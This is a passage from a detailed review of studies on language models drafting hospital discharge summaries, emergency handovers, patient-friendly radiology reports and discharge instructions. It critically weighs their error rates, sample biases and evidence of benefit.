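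The doctors judged that 88 of the drafts could not have caused harm even if left unedited. According to the conference abstract *MedAgentBrief*, 11 could have caused mild harm, though the doctors thought this unlikely for nine of them. (A Stanford press article gives 21, which can't be right because the total would then be 110 instead of 100.) The doctors judged one draft likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* says that this draft recorded a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the patient had already finished nine days of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated infection. A family doctor could have stopped them too early. Two independent reviewers later disagreed with the doctors about this error, the most serious in the pilot, and decided that the draft posed no risk.

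Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.03). This is about twice the fall in exhaustion in the UCLA trial of ambient scribes, but the study had ten doctors and no comparison group, and two of the doctors got worse. Mental workload did not change significantly.

The time saved was small. Of seven doctors with earlier data, five became faster and two slower. The largest drop in a doctor's median time per summary was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, and it was not statistically significant. In nearly a third of their estimates, doctors put the saving above 15 minutes per summary, which is more than the 10.7 minutes that doctor had been spending in the document. The estimates may still be partly right, because the computer logged time spent in the discharge summary, and a doctor who has to read a long record first may do much of the work elsewhere. April Liang, a Stanford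 hospitalist and co-author, said that a draft was most useful when she met a patient with a long stay shortly before discharge. One draft included an anaemia that was not the reason for the stay but that the family doctor needed to know about.

### What 100 rated drafts can show

Each email came with an optional feedback form, so the 100 rated drafts were not a random sample. Doctors rated 88 of the 219 drafts they had used (40%) but 12 of the 165 they had not used (7%). Used drafts therefore made up 88% of the rated sample, compared with 57% of all discharges.

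The sample could therefore be too favourable. A doctor who opens a bad draft, deletes it and writes her own summary has little reason to fill in a form about it. But some drafts may have gone unused because the doctor had already finished a summary or never opened the email. The pilot's figures do not distinguish between these cases, and 153 unused drafts have no rating.

No doctor rated any draft as likely to cause severe harm. By the rule of three, which the section on counting errors explains, finding no cases in 100 drafts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. That would be 11 or 12 of the pilot's 384 discharges, or 600 a year in a hospital with 20,000. For moderate harm, one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 5%. The result does rule out a very dangerous tool. If one draft in ten had been dangerous, the chance of finding none in 100 would have been about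 1 in 38,000.

These limits assume a random sample and raters who notice everything, and the pilot had neither. Its raters knew the patients, which helps in spotting omissions, but they were busy. In the San Francisco admissions study, two hospitalists read all the notes for each summary and found an average of 1.75 omissions in the model's text. The Stanford doctors reported omissions in only one draft in four. Part of the gap may be because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much better model than GPT-4 Turbo, and part is probably because the Stanford doctors searched less. The pilot's doctors rated the harm that unedited text could cause, but the pilot did not measure how patients fared after discharge.

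Stanford kept MedAgentBrief running for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, before introducing a similar tool from its record supplier. The pilot's results are therefore for a tool that the hospital no longer uses.

### Drafts before and after editing in Seoul

Song and colleagues compared a model's raw drafts with the versions doctors produced by editing them. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they repeated the same cases by editing drafts from a small model based on Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. Three other physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

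| Measure | Written by hand | Raw draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Concision | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing lowered the scores for completeness and correctness. The drop in completeness makes sense, since the doctors cut text and the notes became more concise. The drop in correctness is harder to explain. The doctors might have introduced mistakes, but the raters may also have come to recognise the raw drafts, because there were only 50 and they saw each one six times, next to six different edited versions. When the team counted only the first rating of each case, the only significant difference was that the edited notes were more concise. The raters also agreed poorly on correctness (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

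The team checked the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication. The doctors' handwritten notes had left out the same facts in 21 of 36 instances, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant. The fabrication was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. Correcting one draft in 50 barely changes an average score, so this check shows better what the editing achieved. Catching such errors is the main reason for having a doctor read the drafts.

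With the drafts, the median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Some of this saving may come from the order of the test, because every doctor had written up the same patients an hour earlier.

### Summaries built into the record

Most hospitals will get these tools from the company that supplies their record system. In *Healthcare Intelligence*, a presentation about Epic's products, McGunigal (2025) counted 374 Epic customers using generative AI by May 2025. Bruce (2026) reported in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained its own link to Epic in September 2026.

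In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, evaluated IP Insights, an Epic tool that summarises hospital patients' records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an article on a health technology site, gives the main results. The team built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and looked for fabrications. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or on average about seven of the roughly 60 statements in each summary.

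That is about 30 times the rate the San Francisco hospitalists found in GPT-4 Turbo's text (0.23 per summary), and in the Stanford pilot only two drafts in 100 had any fabrication. The Epic tool may be worse, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from the checking method. Software that checks every statement will flag things a doctor would overlook, and some of them will be reasonable inferences. Vachhani and colleagues found with visit notes that a more lenient review standard can lower the rate sharply. The detector matched physicians' judgement on 96.95% of statements, but that test used only five summaries. If it makes mistakes on 3% of statements generally, the true rate by the physicians' standard could be from about 9% to 15%. Yesil Science is too confident in saying that nearly one clinical fact in eight was invented.

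The tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. The figure is hard to judge alone because hospital notes repeat each other so much that a few well-chosen ones could contain nearly everything important. Grolleau and colleagues' list of key facts would show how often an important fact appeared only in the other 94%, which would be more useful to know.

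Consistency was poor. When the team regenerated summaries with the tool, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. The test is strict, because one changed statement in 60 is enough to fail it, but inconsistency still matters on a ward. The day and night doctors may read different summaries of the same patient, and neither will know what the other's version left out. Mehri and colleagues generated each Dutch summary only once, so their study could not have detected such differences.

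Clinicians may stop reading such summaries. In a randomised trial described in Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026), Chin, Lukac and colleagues gave some of 284 outpatient clinicians Epic's automatic chart summaries for 90 days. These clinicians opened or otherwise used 14.2% of the summaries, and the share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. The summaries saved 1.2 seconds per patient, and 57.1% of users raised concerns about wrong information or the tool's limits.

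Yet work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, about as much as with Nabla's scribe in the UCLA trial. The summaries seem unlikely to have caused this, since clinicians mostly ignored them. As in the scribe trials, getting a new tool may itself have improved the clinicians' answers. If so, the fall in burnout in Stanford's uncontrolled pilot deserves less weight too.

Clinicians may stay interested in discharge drafts longer than in chart summaries, because a doctor has to produce a discharge summary anyway and the draft replaces some of the writing. A chart summary is extra text to read, and a doctor who does not trust it will read the chart as well.

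### Handing patients over from the emergency department

When an emergency department admits a patient, its doctor hands over to a ward team that has never met them. Genes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff*, had GPT-4 draft the handover for 50 patients in early 2024, following a standard checklist. The emergency clinicians rated the drafts during their shifts, giving a median score of 4 out of 5 for both quality and usefulness. They had safety concerns in three cases (6%), but with so few patients, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

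Some drafts left out relevant medicines or laboratory results. More often, the clinicians disagreed with the model's description of the patient, including how stable the patient was. In a handover, a wrong description can be worse than a missing result, because a ward team with several new patients uses the description to decide whom to see first.

Models did better at condensing a patient's history. For the preprint *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, Golchini and colleagues had 21 emergency physicians compare one-line summaries of 99 visits without knowing whether a model or the treating physician had written them. The model's summaries scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and the physicians' scored 3.40, with smaller leads for the model in completeness and usefulness. Reviewers preferred the model's summary for 50.5% of visits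 and the physician's for 38.4%.

The results probably differ from those of the discharge studies because a hospitalist writing a discharge summary has usually followed the patient for days, while an emergency physician has minutes to search years of notes about a patient they don't know. The model's ratings did not fall as the number of notes grew. The physicians' lines gave more context but sometimes left out important details.

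The emergency clinicians who rated GPT-4's handovers had just examined the patients, so they could recognise a wrong description of how ill someone was. The ward team cannot do that until it has seen the patient. Genes and colleagues want future studies to include the ward team's view.

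## Radiology reports rewritten for patients

Many patients now see their radiology report before a clinician has spoken to them. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, attribute this to changes in law and technology. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires providers to release records to patients immediately. Patients in Britain and the European Union have a legal right to their records, and British patients can read imaging reports on the NHS App. A woman may therefore learn online that her unborn child has died before anyone can tell her in person. But patients generally prefer to know their results before an appointment so they can prepare.

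Few radiologists have time to write a second version of a report for patients. About 40% of British adults struggle with health information, and the average reading age is about nine. Alabed and colleagues also worry that patient access could change the original report. A radiologist who expects questions might leave out a minor finding, or recommend that a team of specialists discuss the case instead of writing "cancer". A separate plain version could let radiologists keep writing frankly for other doctors.

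### What the plain version has to keep

A patient needs to know what the radiologist found, how sure the radiologist is, how big the finding is and what should happen next. Take this invented report:

> 14 mm low-density lesion in the right lobe of the liver, most likely a cyst. Metastasis cannot be excluded. MRI of the liver recommended within four weeks.

A faithful simplification might read:

> The scan shows a spot about 14 mm (just over half an inch) wide in the right side of your liver. It is most likely a cyst, a pocket of fluid that is usually harmless, but this scan cannot rule out a cancer that has spread from another part of the body. The radiologist recommends an MRI scan of your liver within four weeks.

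If the model leaves out the sentence about cancer, the rest is still true and the patient will probably feel better, but the MRI will look like a formality for something harmless, and a patient who is busy or has to pay for it may not go. If the model also shortens "most likely a cyst" to "a harmless cyst", it turns the radiologist's best guess into a diagnosis. The opposite mistake is to write "you may have liver cancer" and leave out the cyst, which frightens someone who is probably well.

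*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists lost nuance and poorly conveyed uncertainty among the risks of simplification. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) measured how often models lose such nuance by altering real reports and checking whether the plain-language versions changed too. In one gallbladder report, for example, they replaced "no evidence" of inflammation with "cannot exclude". The model passed because its new summary told the patient that inflammation "cannot be ruled out".

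The team did this with 300 CT and MRI reports and six models. GPT-5-mini, the most faithful of the six, missed 22.3% of changes to words of certainty, 21.2% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial" and 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms, but only 8.1% of changes to diseases. Of the words the team singled out, "suspicious" had the worst result, with 24 misses in 46 cases. Models apparently treat the disease as content and the words around it as style that they may change to make the text friendlier.

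These miss rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary reports. The team made up to 16 changes in a single report, and some produced combinations that no radiologist would write. Another model, GPT-5, listed the differences between the plain versions, and software counted a miss if the altered word was not on the list. A summary that conveyed the change in other words could count as a miss. This would happen more often with "substantial", which has many synonyms, than with the name of a disease, so the gap in miss rates between the two may also be smaller than it looks.

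The models also added information that was not in the reports. Two radiologists and GPT-5 each checked 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three found unsupported content in 66 of them. Of the 100 additions in these 66 summaries, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the original report did not make, and only two were invented diseases. A patient who reads that she needs another scan may try to book one that nobody ordered. In the main test, where GPT-5 was the only judge, it found additions in no more than about 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries, so the radiologists seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. The radiologists also disagreed with each other a good deal about what counted as an addition.

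### A trial with cancer patients

The best-known trial comes from the Technical University of Munich. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (Prucker et al., 2025) enrolled 200 adults with cancer who were having routine CT scans to see whether the disease had changed. Half received the standard report, and the other half received a version that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed.

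The team assigned patients to the two groups alternately, which makes the trial quasi-randomised. Alternation usually produces similar groups, but staff who know which type of report comes next can influence who enters the trial, even unintentionally. Patients also knew which type of report they had.

The median reading time was two minutes for the simplified reports and seven for the standard ones. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of American schooling a text requires, fell from 13.7 (college level) to 8.9 (about ninth grade, age 14 or 15).

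Patients also rated the reports on nine seven-point scales. Those who received simplified reports had 13.3 times the odds of giving a higher rating for comprehension (95% confidence interval 9.3 to 18.9) and 5.5 times the odds for usefulness (3.6 to 8.4). Their odds of reporting a higher mental workload were 0.18 times those of the other group. The odds ratios were larger for clarity (20.6) and readability (42.2), according to Yee in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*.

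If 30% of patients with standard reports rated their comprehension above some point on the scale, an odds ratio of 13 implies that about 85% of those with simplified reports did. That is a very large difference, though it is not 13 times as many patients. But the scales recorded how well patients felt they understood, and patients may rate a report generously when they can see that it was rewritten for them.

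The radiologists found these errors in the 100 simplified reports:

| Type of error | Reports affected | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 6% | 4% |
| Omissions | 7% | 4% |
| Inappropriate additions | 3% | none |

Between four and eight reports therefore contained a severe error, depending on how many had both a severe inaccuracy and a severe omission. With only 100 reports, even the lower figure is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

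A radiologist reviewed every simplified report before a patient saw it, so the trial's good results are not evidence for sending a model's text straight to patients. A hospital that skipped the review would probably keep most of the gain in reading time, but based on the trial's figures, it would also send four to eight seriously wrong explanations to every 100 cancer patients.

### Models that run inside the hospital

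Llama is an open-weight model, so a hospital can download it and run it on its own computers without patients' reports leaving the hospital. With a closed-weight model such as GPT-4o, the hospital has to send the reports to a supplier, which data protection rules may restrict.

*Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (Proff, Salam and colleagues, 2026) is a Bonn study that compared GPT-4o, a proprietary model, with two open-weight models. Two radiologists invented 60 realistic German reports, divided equally among X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, to avoid using patient data. Each model simplified all 60 with the same instructions. Twenty-one people without medical training rated how understandable each version was, and two radiologists looked for errors that could harm a patient.

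| | Original | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70b | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Average length in words | 56 | 269 | 244 | 275 |
| Reports with a potentially harmful error | – | 0 | 5 (8.3%) | 6 (10%) |

The lay readers found Llama's versions about as clear as GPT-4o's, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But five of Llama's 60 reports contained an error that could harm a patient. The team gives the example of naming a cancer that began in the liver when the radiologist had described one that had spread there. Patients' clarity ratings don't protect against such mistakes, because a wrong diagnosis is just as easy to read as the right one.

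GPT-4o made no errors in 60 reports, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. The open-weight models might have done better with instructions written for them. All three models date from 2024, and newer models of both kinds are much stronger. In the Munich trial, a slightly later Llama still made severe errors in at least 4% of reports, though those were long reports on patients with cancer.

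Simplified reports in Bonn were nearly five times as long as the originals because the models added definitions and explanations. Based on word counts from short extracts, the originals would take an estimated 15 seconds to read at normal speed, and the simplified versions over a minute. In Munich, where patients read reports on their own cancer, the simplified reports were much quicker to read. Patients with standard reports probably spent much of the seven minutes rereading sentences they had not understood.

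Length could also matter because longer text has more places for errors and takes more work to check. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists at a cancer centre compared short and full-length simplifications of the same reports. They rated the short versions higher for lung cancer, even for completeness, but the pattern was different for colorectal cancer.

### The pooled results of 38 studies

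Alabed and colleagues searched for studies up to 11 November 2025, a week before the Munich trial appeared. They found 38 studies, which covered 12,922 simplified reports and involved 508 assessors (387 lay people and 121 clinicians). All but three used OpenAI's GPT models.

Lay readers rated the original reports 2.16 out of 5 for understandability and the simplified ones 4.04. In the ten studies where the same people rated both, the average difference was 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46). A difference in points is clearer than the 87% improvement the paper reports, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the improvement would be 162%.

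Clinicians gave the simplified reports 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness, but lower scores for being fit to release (3.93) and free of potential harm (3.79). One reason may be that a summary can get each fact right and still mislead through its emphasis. In 120 ratings of ChatGPT's summaries in *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025), reviewers identified no fabricated findings. However, they thought the summary played down something significant in 18% of the ratings and made too much of something minor in 12%.

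Across 13 studies, 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error of any kind (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 10.0%). Only two studies reported a rate for clinically significant errors. They found 38 in 4,037 reports (0.9%), far below the rate of severe errors in Munich. The assessors may have set different thresholds, and reports on cancer that has spread are harder to simplify than most. A cancer department would do better to plan around the Munich figure than the 0.9%.

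The studies are mostly weak. A typical one had 17 lay raters at a single centre. Only eight of the 38 studies enrolled people who were having a scan, 330 in total, and only two of those eight assigned patients at random to simplified or standard reports. The earlier one had 99 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*. Results varied widely between studies, and assessors could often guess which text came from a model because the style is easy to recognise.

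The finding that lay people prefer simplified reports is still convincing because nearly every study supports it by a wide margin. The error rates are less reliable because they combine results from old and newer models. Clinicians rated GPT-4 well above GPT-3.5 for accuracy (4.77 against 4.09), so current models probably make fewer errors than the pooled figure suggests.

### What patients say they understand and what they can answer

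Nearly all of these ratings measure how well people think they understand, and good ratings are easy to get. AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension* reports that 92.6% of the families who answered a survey at two American hospitals felt they understood their child's results better. The hospitals used a classification algorithm to turn reports into interactive web pages.

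A pilot at Emory University in the summer of 2025 also relied on patients' own ratings. Hanzhou Li and colleagues gave 100 outpatients a web application with GPT-5 summaries of their reports, clickable medical terms and short explanatory videos. According to RT Medical, a radiology software company, the median comprehension rating rose from 4 to 5 out of 5. The pilot had no comparison group, and the median could rise by only one point.

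Emory's radiologists edited each summary before the patient saw it, removing about 25 words and adding 0.13 on average. That is about 13 added words per 100 summaries, roughly enough for one sentence telling one patient about a follow-up scan the summary had left out. In Munich, seven reports in 100 had omissions. GPT-5 may leave out less than Llama, but the Emory radiologists may also have cut text without checking the original report for what was missing.

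A quiz is a better test of understanding. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered questions about original and simplified documents.

| Document | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 68.8% | 87.9% |
| MRI reports | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| Surgical reports | 75.2% | 92.9% |
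| Pathology reports | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The gain for pathology reports could be due to chance, but the other gains are large. People who had read a simplified MRI report still got one answer in five wrong, and patients can't tell what they have misunderstood.

*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Almanaa and colleagues, 2026), a much larger randomised survey, found almost no gain. It recruited 803 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each read one brain MRI report, either as the radiologist wrote it or as ChatGPT simplified it. Those who read the simplified version answered 5.78 out of 7 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.61 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about one extra correct answer for every six people.

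There was little room for improvement, since readers of the original already got 80% of the questions right. More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, unlike typical hospital patients. Some also seem to have rushed the survey, which paid 25 cents. Although most had degrees, 73% scored below "adequate" on a standard reading test of health literacy. Careless answers in both groups would hide part of any real difference. The result is therefore a poor guide to how simplification affects worried patients who left school at 16.

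*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) compared three models on 320 reports and then tested simplified reports with 800 patients in a clinical setting. The patients' perceived understanding and measured comprehension both improved significantly. The study also found inconsistent output and missing anatomical details, the kind of loss that Paschali and colleagues saw when they altered anatomical terms. The 2026 researchers recommend the models only as an aid to radiologists.

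Patients' trust in a report seems to depend little on its style. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients compared original reports with ChatGPT's summaries without knowing which was which. They found the summaries clearer, especially for complicated cases, but those who read about simple cases trusted both versions about equally. Alabed and colleagues include a study of 32 patients in which the radiologist's report scored slightly higher for trust (4.48 against 4.09).

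### Whether plain language calms people

In a July 2025 survey by Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues, 1,815 US adults imagined they had just had a lung cancer screening scan (RSNA, *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*). Each participant read three real reports, one clear, one mixed and one highly suspicious for cancer. After each original, they read a plain-language ChatGPT version that a radiologist had checked. With the plain versions, participants reported better understanding and less worry, and they were more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day.

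Everyone in the survey read the original report first. By the time they reached the plain version, they had already experienced the shock and read the content once, so almost any second explanation might have helped. The same problem affects *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, a study of heart ultrasound reports. Patients' and relatives' anxiety rose after they read the conventional report and fell after they read the patient-friendly one, but the study had no comparison group to show how much it would have fallen anyway.

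Alarifi and colleagues compared separate groups and found no difference in anxiety, with average scores of 3.24 for the simplified report and 3.23 for the original. The 800 patients in the clinical validation did report significantly less anxiety with simplified reports. The people in the MRI survey, however, were reading about a stranger's brain and had little reason to worry.

In the MRI survey, people who scored higher on the quiz were also slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). Alarifi and colleagues call this the "paradox of clarity" and suggest that medical jargon can shield patients from bad news. That is plausible for a patient with a serious finding, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People who rushed through the survey would score low on the quiz however anxious they were, and that alone can produce a correlation. The randomised comparison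 can't settle the question either, because the gain in quiz scores was tiny. If better understanding caused anxiety at the rate the correlation implies, that gain would raise anxiety by about 0.02 of a point, far too little to detect.

A plain-language report of bad news should sometimes worry the reader. The patient with the liver lesion needs to be concerned enough to attend her MRI scan, and a simplified report that calmed her by omitting the possibility of cancer would score well on an anxiety scale. Studies that measure anxiety without asking what patients intend to do next can't show whether the reassurance was justified. The lung screening survey asked about willingness to wait, but waiting may be a bad choice after a suspicious scan, though it is a good one after a clear scan.

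### Who gains most

People who find medical English hard seem to gain the most. In the lung screening survey, participants who rated their own English and health literacy as low benefited most, according to Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports*. The tiny effect in the MRI survey, whose participants were highly educated, fits this pattern. Older people, outpatients and patients with chronic heart failure benefited particularly from the rewritten heart ultrasound reports.

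In the clinical validation, better-educated patients understood more, and older patients understood more than younger ones with the same education. Patients who struggle to read may gain the most from a simplified report and still understand less than well-educated patients do.

Researchers have least studied the people who could gain the most from plain-language reports. Participants in the 38 pooled studies tended to be young, English-speaking and well educated. Online surveys miss people who don't use the internet, who also won't see a plain report on a patient portal.

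Simplifying a report also doesn't add information the radiologist left out. In *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*, people were still unsure about urgency, next steps, risk and prognosis after reading the simplified reports. Patients who have helped to design such reports ask for much the same information, and many want to see the original and plain versions side by side. A radiologist often can't answer these questions from the scan alone, because the answers depend on the patient's history and wishes. A model pushed towards helpful answers may answer them anyway, which could be why invented follow-up advice was so common in Paschali and colleagues' test.

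### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

The easiest way for patients to get a simplified report is to paste the original into a public chatbot rather than wait for the hospital's version. OpenAI introduced a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026 (Hardner, 2026). None of the 38 studies in the meta-analysis observed patients using a model on their own reports, so the evidence on this use is indirect.

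*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports* (Bozer and Pekçevik, 2025) simulated patients' use of chatbots. In May 2025, Bozer and Pekçevik gave 100 real reports to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, asked each one "Can you explain my radiology report?" and kept the first answer. Two radiologists rated the answers together. All three chatbots scored 1.97 out of 2 for medical correctness.

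An answer counted as fully correct if it accurately reflected the main findings, so extra advice did not necessarily lower that score. The radiologists rated such advice separately, from 0 for none to 2 for a clear diagnostic or treatment suggestion, and the averages were 1.09 for ChatGPT, 1.50 for Gemini and 1.69 for Copilot. They counted, for example, a suggestion that steroids might be necessary for a possible nerve disease. Some of this advice may be sensible, but the software's only information about the patient is the text she pasted in.

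ChatGPT's answers were the easiest to read, but they also acknowledged uncertainty the least (0.88 out of 2, against 1.62 for Copilot). The chatbots explained the same reports, so the difference comes from how they wrote. A patient choosing between them would probably prefer ChatGPT's answer, which might omit a caveat such as "cannot exclude" from her report. The study left out completely normal reports and follow-up scans. No patients took part, so it can't show how they would have interpreted the answers.

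Real use differs from this test in ways that could help or harm patients. A patient can ask the chatbot to explain a word again, which she can't do with a printed summary. She can also ask "Do I have cancer?", a question the radiologist may have deliberately left open. She may paste only half the report, or leave out that she had the same spot five years ago. The chatbot can also answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

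Privacy is a further problem. A hospital can protect patient data by signing a contract with a supplier or running an open-weight model itself, but a patient who pastes a full report into a chatbot may also send her name and date of birth. Proff and colleagues warn that cloud services may keep such text to improve their products. Alarifi and colleagues advise against putting identifiable information into chatbots that a health organisation has not approved. Deleting the name and date of birth first takes a few seconds and does not change the explanation.

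Many patients seem willing to accept summaries without a clinician's check. When the Emory team asked patients about summaries that no clinician had edited, 28% said they would be somewhat comfortable with them and 26% very comfortable. Those patients had just used summaries that radiologists had edited, which may have made the model look more reliable than it was.

Doctors will often not know that a patient has used AI to rewrite a report, since few in the AMA survey thought that most of their patients told them about using AI. A doctor who asks "What have you read about your scan so far?" may discover that the AI version left out a phrase such as "cannot exclude", and can explain it before the patient decides whether to attend the next scan.

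## Discharge instructions and replies to patients' messages

Language models now draft discharge instructions and replies to patients' messages. Discharge instructions tell patients what to do once they are home, while a discharge summary is written for the next clinician. American hospitals usually print the instructions in an "after-visit summary". The messages are questions that patients send to clinicians through the patient portal, the website or app where patients can read their records.

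### What discharge instructions have to contain

A woman going home after treatment for heart failure needs to know which medicines to take, at what dose, and which of her old ones to stop. She also needs to know the warning signs, such as sudden weight gain or breathlessness when she lies flat, what number to call if they appear, and the date, time and place of her next appointment. Other conditions add to the list. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also expected advice on diet, fluids, blood pressure and blood sugar.

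In *Assessing the Quality of Discharge Instructions*, Upneja, Williams and colleagues reviewed 81 after-visit summaries written by staff at a San Francisco hospital in late 2024. Most were in plain language, with 27% containing jargon or requiring more than an eighth-grade reading level. But only 13% gave the date and time of an appointment, and only 21% had care instructions specific to the patient's disease. In 37%, the list of medicines differed from the one the record system had filled in automatically.

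A reading-level formula can't detect any of this because it only measures the length of words and sentences. "Take one white pill at night. Call us if you feel bad" gets an excellent score but is nearly useless. "Stop taking ibuprofen. Take one 40 mg furosemide tablet each morning" scores worse because its drug names are long. The formula also gives "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" the same grade.

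Tests with readers are more informative. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* describes a study of GPT-4 in which 553 adults each read two original discharge notes and two plain-language versions. They scored 1.2 points higher on a four-question quiz with the plain versions. The gain was larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people with little health knowledge. But 486 of the 1,039 people who enrolled did not finish. They were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree, so the study lost many of the people whom the plain versions might have helped most.

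Readers still miss information in clear text. Holderried (2026) tested GPT-4's letters on standardised patients, people trained to play a patient, and they failed to recognise 24.3% of the key information. The letters improved their understanding of medicines and practical arrangements, but helped them less in understanding how to prevent complications and least in understanding how to manage the disease day to day.

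### Model-written instructions compared with clinicians' own

Awesome Capital's *AI Beats Physicians After-Visit Summaries for Hospital Patients* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, describes a comparison of after-visit summaries for 50 patients. Milla Kviatkovsky of UC San Diego Health presented the comparison at the Society of Hospital Medicine's 2026 meeting. Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-4, and Gemma 3n 2B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, each rewrote the doctor's account of the stay for readers at a sixth-grade level. Five physicians rated the versions without knowing who or what had written them.

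| Rating | Doctors | Copilot | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 66.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Clear about what to do | 56.7% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| No potential for harm | 80% | 96% | 90% |

The raters saw potential for harm in ten of the doctors' 50 summaries, five of Gemma's and two of Copilot's. The difference between Gemma and the doctors could easily be due to chance. Only one physician rated each patient's three versions, so the study can't show whether another physician would have agreed. The models worked from the doctor's account, not the whole record, so they would repeat any mistake in it. Such accounts also seldom include appointment times. Kviatkovsky is now repeating the study with patients as raters.

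An earlier test gave worse results. In *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, published in 2024, GPT-3.5 wrote instructions from 100 discharge summaries, and 18% of the instructions had potentially harmful problems that came from the model. Hallucinations appeared in 6% and new medicines in 3%. Models have improved a great deal since, but the two studies used different raters and definitions of harm, so the gap between their results is a poor measure of that progress.

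In *Provider Perspectives on Generative AI*, submitted to *JMIR AI* in March 2026, Han, Abdelati and colleagues surveyed 76 emergency department clinicians. The participants rated three sets of discharge instructions, two written by people and one by a model. The model's text scored highest, with a larger lead over the shorter of the two human-written sets. But at least 88% of the participants recognised it as AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. They also rated only one AI-written text, which is weak evidence about the quality of others. Clinicians then wrote instructions with ChatGPT. All who completed this part were satisfied, and only 26% asked ChatGPT for a second attempt. The survey measured opinions, and a satisfied clinician may still have overlooked a warning sign missing from the instructions.

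In a study by Cheng and colleagues, residents (doctors in training) at a Chinese hospital used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 to draft instructions for 101 patients with diabetic kidney disease, then revised the drafts. Four specialists compared the revised drafts with instructions that other residents had written for the same patients during ordinary work. The AI-assisted version scored at least one point higher out of five for 100 of the patients, and no lower for the other.

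The study's design probably explains part of a result this uniform. The specialists knew which version was which, and one group of residents wrote for the study while the other wrote during ordinary ward work. The pattern by severity is more informative. The unaided residents' scores for accuracy and safety fell as the kidney disease got worse, but the AI-assisted scores did not. The AI-assisted instructions were significantly more accurate only for patients in the two most severe stages of the disease. If the specialists had simply liked the model's tidy format, the AI-assisted scores would have been higher at every stage, so the model may really help most when there is a lot to organise.

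### How a drafted reply reaches the inbox

Epic announced a pilot of drafted replies to patients' messages in April 2023, and many American health systems have since adopted the tool, according to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at a Dutch university hospital. When a patient sent a message, one model classified it as general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using the message, instructions for that category and selected facts from the record, such as the patient's age, allergies, medicines and future appointments.

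The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose between "start with draft" and a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft without first opening it for review.

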